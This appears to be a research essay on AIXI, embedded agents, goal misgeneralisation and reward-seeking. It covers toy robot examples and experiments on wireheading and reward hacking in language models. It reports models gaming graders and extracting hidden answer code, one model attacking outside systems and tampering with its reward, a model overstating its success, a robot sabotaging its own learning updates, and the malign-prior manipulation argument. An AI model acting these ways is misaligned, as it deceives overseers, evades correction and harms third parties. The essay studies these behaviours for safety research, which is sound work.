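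*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses this device to build a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as the one predicting them, so each agent has the truth among its hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the method to a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Self-AIXI's convergence proof had assumed this consistency. All the 2025 paper's results are limit computable, so an ordinary computer could approach such an agent.

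Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. Its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself. There are also many possible reflective oracles, and nobody has found a reason to prefer one over the others.

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) argues that AIXI is incomputable and depends on the choice of programming language because it separates mind from environment. He proposes defining learning within the environment and preferring the model that covers the widest range of tasks, not the shortest one. The reflective version of AIXI suggests that this separation is not the whole cause. It can include agents like itself in its environment, but it still needs a starting prior and more computation than any machine could finish.

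### Cooperating with a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent's actions can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do, and this changes which action looks best.

They illustrate the difference with two identical agents that play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. AIXI would treat the other player's choice as independent of its own present action. If it expects the other to cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so it always defects.

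An embedded agent may instead assign probability *p* to the other player making the same choice as it does. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* and defecting 5 − 4*p*, so the agent cooperates if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers call this *evidential decision theory*, because the agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Under the rival theory, *causal decision theory*, the agent considers only what its action causes, and so defects.

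The preference for short programs supports the belief that agents are alike. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, while describing an agent and its copy takes only slightly more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

They also prove that such agents eventually come close to choosing the best response to their own beliefs, if the true universe is among their hypotheses. This does not guarantee cooperation, because the agents may hold false beliefs about actions they never take. The theory covers only idealised agents, though Meulemans and colleagues consider it a good model for systems built on language models, which predict actions and observations together.

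### What a physical approximation would lose, keep and gain

Unlike AIXI, an approximation built as a physical machine could not be sure that it would later carry out the plan it makes now, since damage or an upgrade could change how it chooses. Its thinking, unlike AIXI's, would also take time, use energy and give off signs that others can detect, so the agent that thinks most may not receive the most reward.

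An agent inside the world would keep AIXI's aim if it were designed to. Wyeth's agent, the reflective version of AIXI and the embedded universal agents all still maximise expected reward. Embedding also doesn't weaken the argument that AIXI would tamper with its reward, because a camera and a reward chip are ordinary computable objects.

An agent that pursues reward and understands that its computer makes its choices has reason to guard that computer, to want a faster one, and to consider what its copies will do. AIXI's equation doesn't directly give AIXI any of these reasons. Bensinger thought an agent without such understanding would be unlikely to improve itself dramatically, though it might still destroy itself by accident. A practical learner may start with this understanding, because its training data can include descriptions of computers, how they fail, and the programs that run on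 them.

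## When a learned concept diverts an agent

The difference between pursuing a concept and pursuing reward is clearest when pursuing the concept no longer brings reward. Four robots in an invented example are in this position. The numbers are easy to check, and the robots are far simpler than any system in use.

At every step, a robot chooses between action C, which tidies the room, and action D, which pulls a lever it has never tried. For the first 100 steps it does C and gets a reward of 1 each time. Then the trainer changes the rules without warning, so that D brings a reward of 1 and C brings nothing. The robot takes whichever action looks better now, stays with C if the two look equal, and never tries anything just to learn from it. AIXI would also count what it might learn from D, so this rule can only make the robot slower to switch. How many times does C have to fail before the robot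 tries D?

### One change of reward, four robots

The **Bayesian robot** is a miniature AIXI with two hypotheses. In one, C goes on paying, and the program for this is 10 bits long. In the other, the reward moves to D after step 100, which takes 13 bits to describe. The three extra bits make the odds 8 to 1 that C still pays. Each hypothesis gives a 0.9 chance of reward to the action it favours and 0.1 to the other. The first 100 rewards leave the odds at 8 to 1, because both hypotheses predicted them equally well. Then C fails, which had a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second:

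$$\frac{8}{1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=\frac{8}{9}$$

D now has an expected reward of about 0.52 and C about 0.48, so the robot switches after one failure.

The **counting robot** also searches for the action with the most reward, but it predicts reward only from how often each action has produced it. It uses the formula from the context trees of Veness and colleagues, which adds ½ to the number of successes and 1 to the number of trials. After *n* failures, its estimate for C is 100.5/(101 + *n*), while its estimate for the untried lever is 0.5. The estimates are equal after 100 failures, so the robot needs 101 before it prefers the lever.

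The **value learner** stores a number for each action and moves that number a tenth of the way towards each reward the action brings. This is the temporal-difference update with no later situation to consider. Both numbers started at 0.5, and 100 rewards have brought the one for C to within 0.00002 of 1. Each failure now multiplies C's number by 0.9. It falls to 0.53 after six failures and 0.48 after seven, which is below the other action's 0.5, so the robot switches.

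The **tidy-minded robot** attaches its stored value to the concept of a tidy room, judges its plans by that value, and understands how its own learning works. Suppose it has 100 steps left and values a tidy room at 1 and a pull of the lever at 0.5. If it lets its learning continue, it will tidy seven more times and then pull the lever 93 times, for a total of 7 + 46.5 = 53.5 by its present values. If it uses ten steps to disable the learning updates and tidies in the other 90, the total is 90. Sabotage is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 47 steps, and if it succeeds, no number of failures will make the robot switch to the lever.

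| Robot | Failures of C before it tries D | The same, after 1,000 rewards instead of 100 | Why it stays with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | It considers a change of rules unlikely |
| Counting | 101 | 1,001 | None of its hypotheses includes a change of rules |
| Value learner | 7 | 7 | Its stored value lags behind the evidence |
| Tidy-minded | 7, or never if it can stop its own learning | The same | It values tidy rooms and protects that value |

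### A poor model can be worse than a stale value

The counting robot shares AIXI's aim and plans by search. The value learner does neither, yet the counting robot wastes far more steps because of its model class. Veness and colleagues explain that their counting formula comes from a Bayesian analysis with a prior over every fixed chance of reward between 0 and 1, so the counting robot updates as correctly as the Bayesian one. But in all of its hypotheses, C's chance of giving a reward never changes, so under any of them the first 100 steps are as good a guide to step 150 as the last 50 are.

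The actual agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, would not be this slow, because its trees can also use recent rewards. Suppose one tree keeps separate counts for what happens after a success and after a failure. When C first fails, the tree has no record of either action following a failure, so both get 0.5 and the robot stays with C. The second failure lowers C to 0.25, so the robot tries D, which succeeds. But after a success, C has worked 99 times out of 100, so the robot goes back to C. It alternates between the two for about 200 steps, until C has failed 101 times in all. The robot can avoid this if the tree also uses the last action, because a success with the lever is then a new situation, in which C has no record.

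How quickly the Bayesian robot switches also depends on its hypotheses. Three extra bits is a low estimate for describing a change at a particular time, since writing the number 100 in binary takes seven. With seven extra bits, the odds start at 128 to 1, and the robot needs three failures to switch. Each failure divides the odds by nine, so even a hundred extra bits would require only 32 failures. But a robot with no hypothesis about the lever would never switch.

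The value learner's delay depends on two numbers its designer chose, the step size and the lever's starting value. With a step size of 0.01, the first 100 rewards raise the value of C only to about 0.82, and the robot then needs 49 failures instead of seven. The lever's starting value matters more. If it were 0 instead of 0.5, the value of C would shrink towards 0 but never fall below it, and the robot would tidy forever without reward. This is one reason the convergence theorems for such learners rely on random actions.

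### Which robot cares about tidiness?

In the terms used so far, the last three robots are all diverted by a concept, since they tidy when the lever would bring more reward. But tidiness doesn't help explain what the counting robot and the value learner do, because the numbers would be the same if C were kicking a ball.

We can separate them by giving each robot better information. Suppose that, after the change of rules, each robot receives a reliable record of someone else pulling the lever ten times and being rewarded each time, and learns from it as if the experience were its own. The counting robot now switches after five failures instead of 101, the value learner after two instead of seven, and the Bayesian robot without any. The tidy-minded robot may believe the record completely. It may even have the Bayesian robot's model of the world and know after one failure that pulling the lever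 is rewarded. It still tidies, and the record only gives it another reason to keep its learning switched off.

I don't expect a definition based on behaviour to capture this difference, and the usual definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour to decide whether it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. One is a mixture of agents with various goals, and the other is a mixture of "devices", policies that nobody has optimised for anything.

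By this test, a robot that repeats one movement in an unchanging room might be a device. If someone moves the furniture every day and the robot still leaves the room tidy, a goal explains its behaviour better. But a value learner could also pass the test if its stored value were attached to tidy rooms in general rather than to one movement. It would look just like the robot with the goal for seven failures.

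To protect a value, an agent also needs foresight, which a learned concept does not provide. The forum discussion *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* describes experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuitry. The rats pressed it repeatedly, even instead of eating. Presumably no rat foresaw, before its first press, how the lever would affect its interest in food. A person with that kind of foresight might refuse an addictive drug for fear of wanting it later.

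### Time spent thinking

All four robots choose instantly, as AIXI does. A physical robot needs time to think, and it can lose reward that way too. Suppose the Bayesian robot needs one step of thought before each action and the value learner needs none. In the 100 steps after the change, the value learner fails seven times and earns 93. The Bayesian robot has better beliefs and fails only once, but it acts only 50 times and earns 49, about half as much.

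A robot could therefore want reward, know that pulling the lever gives it, and still get none because it is working out the best order for the books on a shelf. The robot has no false belief and doesn't value tidiness for its own sake. It is hard to call this a mistake while it is happening, because thinking sometimes leads to more reward. If ten steps of thought would reveal an action that gives a reward of 2 per step instead of 1, they are worth taking whenever the robot has more than 20 steps left.

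A designer could treat thinking as another kind of action, so that the robot learns from reward which thoughts are worth having. This should reduce the waste, but it also brings back the problem of stale values. If thinking about shelves used to lead to reward, the robot will keep doing it for a while after it stops being useful.

### How AIXI could seem to have the wrong goal

AIXI stores no values, so it has none that could become outdated or that it would try to protect. Wyeth has pointed out that it could still act much like a robot with the wrong goal if its prior gives too much weight to a false account of how its rewards arise and it never tests that account.

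To see how, change the example so that tidying keeps paying, but only 0.6 per step, while the lever would pay 1. AIXI has 100 steps left and considers two accounts of its rewards:

- A trainer gives them, wants tidy rooms, and will leave for good as soon as the robot does anything else.
- A machine gives them, and pays more for pulling the lever. This is the true account.

Suppose the odds are 8 to 1 that the trainer, rather than the machine, gives the rewards. Tidying is worth 60 under either account. Pulling the lever is worth 100 if the machine gives the rewards and nothing if the trainer does, so its expected value is 100/9, or about 11, and AIXI tidies. Every tidy room brings 0.6, as expected under both accounts, so the odds are still 8 to 1 at the end.

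Odds of 8 to 1 are not extreme, and they stopped the Bayesian robot for no more than one step. That robot learned from a failure of C, but here C never fails. The prospect that the trainer will leave also matters. If the false account were only that the lever gives no reward, one pull would lose AIXI about 0.5 in reward on average and offer an average gain of about 4.4, so AIXI would try it. A longer life would not help, because the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. With 1,000 steps left, AIXI would expect a total reward of 600 from leaving the lever alone and about 111 from pulling it. In Cohen and Hutter's example of the screen and the camera, more remaining cycles did make a test more attractive, because the reward lost by testing stayed the same.

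This is consistent with the guarantee Aslanides describes, that AIXI eventually learns the true value only of the policy it follows. In the example, AIXI knows exactly how much reward it gets from tidying but can stay wrong about the lever.

A single reliable record of someone pulling the lever without the trainer leaving would change AIXI's behaviour at once, even if an observer might have concluded that it had come to value tidy rooms. The robot that does value tidiness would read the same record and keep tidying. If nobody supplies the record, this difference between them has no practical effect.

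### Where would the excess weight come from?

A badly chosen programming language can give any computable account of reward as much weight as one likes, but the preference for simplicity can favour a false account even in an ordinary language. "Reward for a tidy room" has a shorter program than "reward for a tidy room, unless the owner is still using the papers on the floor". If the exception takes ten more bits, the true account starts with about a thousandth of the false one's weight. Usually this does little harm, because AIXI will sooner or later tidy away the papers, get no reward, and learn the exception. The harm lasts only if the false account gives AIXI a reason to avoid the situations that would show it to be false.

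Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that the universal prior may be *malign*, meaning that it gives substantial weight to hypotheses in which someone is trying to manipulate the predictor. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reconstructs his argument using a civilisation that evolves in another universe with simple laws and wants to influence other universes. The civilisation runs many simulations of our universe as an important decision-maker would see it, and alters each simulation just after an important decision. A predictor that gave weight to being in such a simulation might act to please the simulators.

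The simulation hypothesis could outweigh the ordinary one despite the preference for simplicity, even though it needs a whole extra universe. Solomonoff induction does not include the assumption that a computer is making the predictions, so the ordinary hypothesis needs bits to specify that the data come from a robot's sensors instead of, say, the inside of a star. The simulation hypothesis can need fewer bits for this, because the simulators care only about places where someone makes decisions. Suppose the full address takes 100 bits, and picking it out from a list of decision-makers takes 40. The simulation hypothesis would then have more weight if everything else it adds, including the other universe, took fewer than 60 bits.

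The essay lists many conditions that must hold for the simulators to succeed. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes. The predictor must also work out what they want, which is hard for anything that can only approximate the universal prior. The hypothesis loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. The essay's guess is that the prior is probably not malign in practice, although the argument that it is malign has no obvious logical flaw.

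In the discussion below it, one commenter suggests considering only short, fast programs, which still limits the total prediction error. Another replies that this limit offers little protection against a program with its own aims, which could predict correctly for as long as necessary and then make a false prediction when it mattered. I find this reply persuasive, since one wrong prediction hardly affects the total, but it doesn't show that such a program would have much weight.

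### Can an advanced agent be certain of its goal?

In *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum posts, Michael Cohen describes the problem of the screen and the camera as fundamentally one of goal misgeneralisation. He doubts that a very advanced agent would be certain of any one account of its goal, because that certainty would probably limit its performance in many contexts. He expects the agent to keep several models of what its goal in a familiar situation implies about its goal in a new one.

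The first example supports him. A robot certain that C gives reward would earn nothing in the 100 steps after the change, while the Bayesian robot, at odds of 8 to 1, would lose only one reward. Training that rewards performance across many such changes should therefore favour agents that avoid certainty. But an agent can hold on to a false account without being certain of it. When AIXI believed that the trainer might leave, it gave the true account a probability of one in nine and still never tested it.

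A commenter, cfoster0, objects that Cohen treats the goal as something the agent has to infer, when a competent agent can learn a great deal about how to achieve its goal without changing it. For example, a monk might work out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but decline them because they would redirect his goals. Cohen answers that his assumptions do entail an agent that deliberately models the origin of its reward, and regrets not making this clearer. But the monk and the tidy-minded robot also model the origin of their reward. They don't have to be certain about what brings reward, because they aren't using it to decide what to want.

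Cohen's point about performance still applies to such a robot during training, since it forgoes a reward whenever it tidies a room and gets nothing. But the robot can protect the value it places on tidy rooms without sabotage, and still earn full reward, by pulling the lever for as long as training lasts. In the example, that value falls only when the robot tidies and gets nothing, so pulling the lever leaves it unchanged, although the robot will gradually come to value the lever as well.

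## What experiments show about learners and reward

During training, a robot that pulls the lever only to protect its attachment to tidy rooms behaves just like one that wants the reward. An experiment can tell them apart only if reward and a familiar concept, such as tidiness, favour different actions and the agent knows this. Few experiments so far have met both conditions.

### Small AIXI agents on a grid

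Aslanides tested wireheading in AIXIjs, his software for running small agents related to AIXI in a web browser. The agent searches a grid of tiles and walls for a dispenser that gives rewards. It has one hypothesis for each place the dispenser might be, and it plans with tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW does. In the wireheading test, an agent that steps on the one blue tile changes its own senses so that every later percept brings the maximum reward.

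The agent planned six cycles ahead. It searched for the dispenser normally until the blue tile came within that range, then went straight to the tile. Afterwards it no longer favored useful actions, because every action now gave the same reward.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) added further kinds of blue tile and used grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. Aslanides's tile overwrites the reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. One of the new tiles replaces the function that calculates rewards, so that every situation earns the maximum. Two others falsify what the agent sees, so that it appears to be surrounded by gold wherever it goes. False observations help the agent only if its reward depends on what it observes rather than directly on the state of the world.

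The agents did not always find the shortcut, which Majha and colleagues attributed to limited computing power. When the planner had a long enough horizon, the agents wireheaded consistently. The horizon matters because the agent ignores any reward beyond it. In an invented example, an agent looks six cycles ahead, and a dispenser gives a reward of 100 three times out of four. Spending all six cycles on the dispenser is worth 450 on average. A blue tile five steps away is worth at least 10¹⁶ to this agent, but one seven steps away is worth nothing.

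These results support Ring and Orseau's delusion box argument that an agent like AIXI takes control of its reward once it knows how. They give little evidence about whether a trained network would do the same. Aslanides's agent went straight to a tile it had never visited, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The agent also had no learned values that could compete with reward.

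In another experiment, Aslanides compared two agents with the same aim but different models in a 10 × 10 grid with a single dispenser. One knew that there was only one dispenser. The other treated every tile separately and gave each a high chance of being a dispenser, so it kept exploring after it had found the only one, and earned less. It was looking for reward that its model wrongly led it to expect, but an observer might conclude that it valued exploration for its own sake.

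### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on trained networks comes from the paper on goal misgeneralisation discussed in the last section. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the network still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin.

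This separates the coin from the end of the level, but neither is the reward. A player that pursued only reward could also have headed for the end, since nothing in training contradicted the hypothesis that reaching it produced the reward. AIXI would probably have touched the coin on its way past, because an experiment that takes a step or two and could reveal a new source of reward is usually worthwhile. The network could not have learned from touching the coin, because its parameters stayed fixed during the test and its input was the picture on the screen, without the reward. CoinRun therefore shows that training can leave a network competently pursuing the wrong thing, but it does not show what a learner would do if it kept receiving rewards and could reason about them.

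The obvious remedy is to put the coin in different places during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explain why varying the tasks in this way may not work for a language model that has learned to pursue the approval of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. Such a model earns full reward on any task where it predicts the grader correctly, so training does not correct its goal.

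### What cheating rates can tell us

Language models sometimes exploit a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR cautions that its prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that the model goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at low rates.

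Rates of reward hacking in newer models vary widely between developers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11 per cent and Grok the highest at 78 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A researcher at the center said that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes limit the cheating.

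These rates don't establish a model's goal, because, as Turner pointed out, a model can game a task without pursuing reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treat the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because a model whose only goal was a high score would also avoid cheating wherever it expected to lose points for it.

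### How reward hacking spreads

A model's behaviour outside the tasks on which it learned to cheat is more informative. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it in environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and its misbehaviour spread well beyond cheating.

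In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model in 80 environments they knew were open to cheating, and named the result Hacker-Opus. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it did so after reading that an earlier agent had stopped for ethical reasons and after confirming that the target appeared real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

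When there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. In this respect it is more like BoMAI, the agent that Cohen and colleagues designed to care about one episode at a time, than like AIXI, which plans for reward over its whole future. But unlike BoMAI, Hacker-Opus was not confined to a sealed room, and caring only about the current episode did not stop it from attacking systems outside its task.

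Its good behaviour elsewhere has two plausible explanations. The model might pursue reward whenever it believes some is available, and otherwise fall back on values it learned earlier. Or signs of grading might activate otherwise inactive habits, as shard theory would suggest. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a result that fits both. Hacker-Opus refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to comply by saying that its answer would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A model might comply in that case either because it expects reward or because the request now resembles the tasks on which it learned to cheat.

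Models can also learn to cheat from what they read. In preliminary work (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to cheat but contain no examples of it. The models then cheated more or less than before, depending on the documents. The documents described cheating without rewarding it, so the result supports Turner's later suspicion that models may come to behave the way they have learned AIs behave.

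### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a list of habits or a general aim by looking at behaviour that training never reinforced. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an early case. Researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, have 52 odd preferences. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences, and it began to exploit others too. The 52 behaviours are linked only by the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. If training had only attached value to the behaviours it rewarded, the model would have had no reason to adopt the rest. But the researchers set out to produce a model with a general aim, so the result shows that such an aim is possible, not that it arises without deliberate training.

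Højmark and colleagues looked for the same aim in models that nobody had trained to have it. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

They do this by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that describe a world where the belief is true. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

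One further difficulty is that a model told what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too, and do it for their sake. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against someone else. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences exchanged. The result is the difference between the two copies:

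$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users do not})-R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

Here *f* is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, and *R* is how often it appears. If double quotes appear in 70 per cent of programs from the first copy and 30 per cent of those from the second, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users' preferences over the grader's would produce a negative gap.

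To check the method, they trained three models to please a known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On a set of short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend in a simpler setting, where a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions. In one evaluation, a late version of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

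Quotation marks are deliberately neutral, since a model is unlikely to have a strong preference about them. A test of honesty comes closer to setting reward against a concept that the model might value. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. One set of documents says that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other says the reverse.

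| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed its behaviour little, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect. The early version became more honest after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect this happened because both sets made honesty more prominent in its thinking.

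These results are hard to explain by habit alone, because the model changed its behaviour after its beliefs changed, without receiving any reward in between. The value learner in the last section changed only after its usual action failed, or after it learned from a record of someone else's rewards as if they were its own. The late o3 model needed only new information about what earned reward, so in this respect it is more like AIXI.

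A model's written reasoning does not always show that it aims to satisfy the grader. On tests designed to reveal this aim, the grader came up in 30 to 32 per cent of the o3 versions' written reasoning, but they acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent of cases. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the network away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

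### How far the result reaches

A companion summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same test on two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b but changed much less for Kimi K2.5. This difference matched Redwood's impression of how deeply each model had learned to cheat.

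The effect may not appear in every model trained this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not replicate. One small project cannot overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any amount of such training is enough. Reward-seeking may need more of this training, or a more capable model.

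Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The tidy-minded robot that pulls the lever throughout training would count as a reward-seeker by their measure. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues more broadly that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that they carry different risks. For instance, a model might care about whatever makes training preserve its current behaviour, which would usually lead to the same actions in training as caring about reward.

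Some behaviour of current models looks more like outdated habit than the pursuit of a goal. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* discusses the tendency of Anthropic's Opus models to make their work look more successful than it is. The author finds it easy to persuade Opus that the user dislikes this, but almost impossible to get it to act accordingly. A model that aimed to satisfy the user would change once it knew. Opus accepts the fact and keeps overstating its success, much as the value learner would keep its old behaviour if it read about the lever without treating the reading as experience. The same developer's training can evidently produce both habit and the pursuit of reward, so whether language models pursue reward may depend on the kind of task.

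### Rats, drugs and refusal

The term "wireheading" comes from the lever-pressing rats described in the last section. James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the rats' brains and published the experiments in 1954. Majha and colleagues note that people with electrodes in their brains have also stimulated themselves compulsively.

The electrode produces the brain's reward signal without food, warmth or anything else that normally causes it, and the rats kept pressing the lever to get that signal. A simple value learner would do the same once an accidental press had raised the value of pressing, so this behavior is not strong evidence that rats seek reward as AIXI does. Stronger evidence would be a rat that understood what the lever did before it had ever felt the current, and went to find the lever for that reason.

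People can know in advance how intense a drug would feel, but, as Byrnes's example of cocaine suggests, this knowledge seldom leads them to seek it out. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that repeated use can make a person want a drug much more without making them like it more. On their account, the sight of a syringe or a familiar bar can set off a craving stronger than any pleasure the drug still gives. If they are right, the value stored for the drug and its cues no longer matches the experience that first produced it.

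A smoker who is trying to quit may throw away a full packet in the evening because he expects to want a cigarette in the morning. His concern for his health or his children conflicts with a desire that past reward has trained into him, and he acts before that desire can lead him to smoke. Byrnes's account predicts this kind of conflict, since the plan to quit is made of concepts that have values of their own.

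But AIXI might throw the packet away too, just as a reward maximizer might decline cocaine, if quitting brought more total reward. Nobody can check whether it does, because nobody knows what counts as reward in the human brain or how to add it up over a lifetime. The human evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that learned values can oppose an immediate reward, but gives little support for the claim that they can oppose the highest total reward. Artificial learners are better subjects for that question, because their developers choose the reward and can record all of it.

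### A test that would separate the two

A better test could use most of the method of Højmark and colleagues. The test should begin with a concept that training has rewarded for a long time, such as honesty. The researchers would then teach the model exactly how much reward each action brings and ask it to predict its score for each. Without this check, they could not tell whether a model that stayed honest was mistaken about the reward, like AIXI with a false account of its trainer.

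The next step is to put a price on the concept. Suppose a dishonest action brings a reward of 1 and an honest one brings 1 − *d*. Let *c* be the value that the model places on honesty itself, in units of reward. It should give up honesty when

$$1>(1-d)+c,\qquad\text{that is, when } d>c$$

A model that chooses actions only by their reward has a *c* of 0, and becomes dishonest as soon as it has learned that dishonesty earns slightly more. One with a *c* of 0.3 stays honest when honesty lowers its reward by 0.2, but not when honesty lowers it by 0.4. Real models are less consistent, so researchers would vary the difference in reward and look for the point at which the model chooses each action half the time.

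They would measure *c* at many stages of training and in models of different sizes. If stronger learners converge on AIXI's aim, *c* should fall towards 0 as training and capability increase. If learned concepts continue to shape what learners aim for, *c* should level off above 0. The promise test is only a start, because it compares two stages of one model's training and does not vary the price.

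The model's first choice matters most because it comes before any reward has arrived under the new rules. A model that switches at once is using the information it already has. A model that switches only after several lower-than-expected rewards is revising stored values, and the number of such rewards measures how slowly it does so. An experiment that measured only behaviour after further training would confuse the two.

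Some of the trials should also have no consequences for the model. If it believes that its score will be recorded but will not affect its training or whether anyone uses it, a model that seeks reward only to protect its values has no reason to sacrifice anything for the score, and should go back to being honest. A model that wants the reward itself should still seek it. It is hard to make the model believe this, because a more capable model is more likely to suspect that the results will influence how its developers train it next. Researchers should therefore start with versions too weak to suspect this, and repeat the same measurement on more capable ones.
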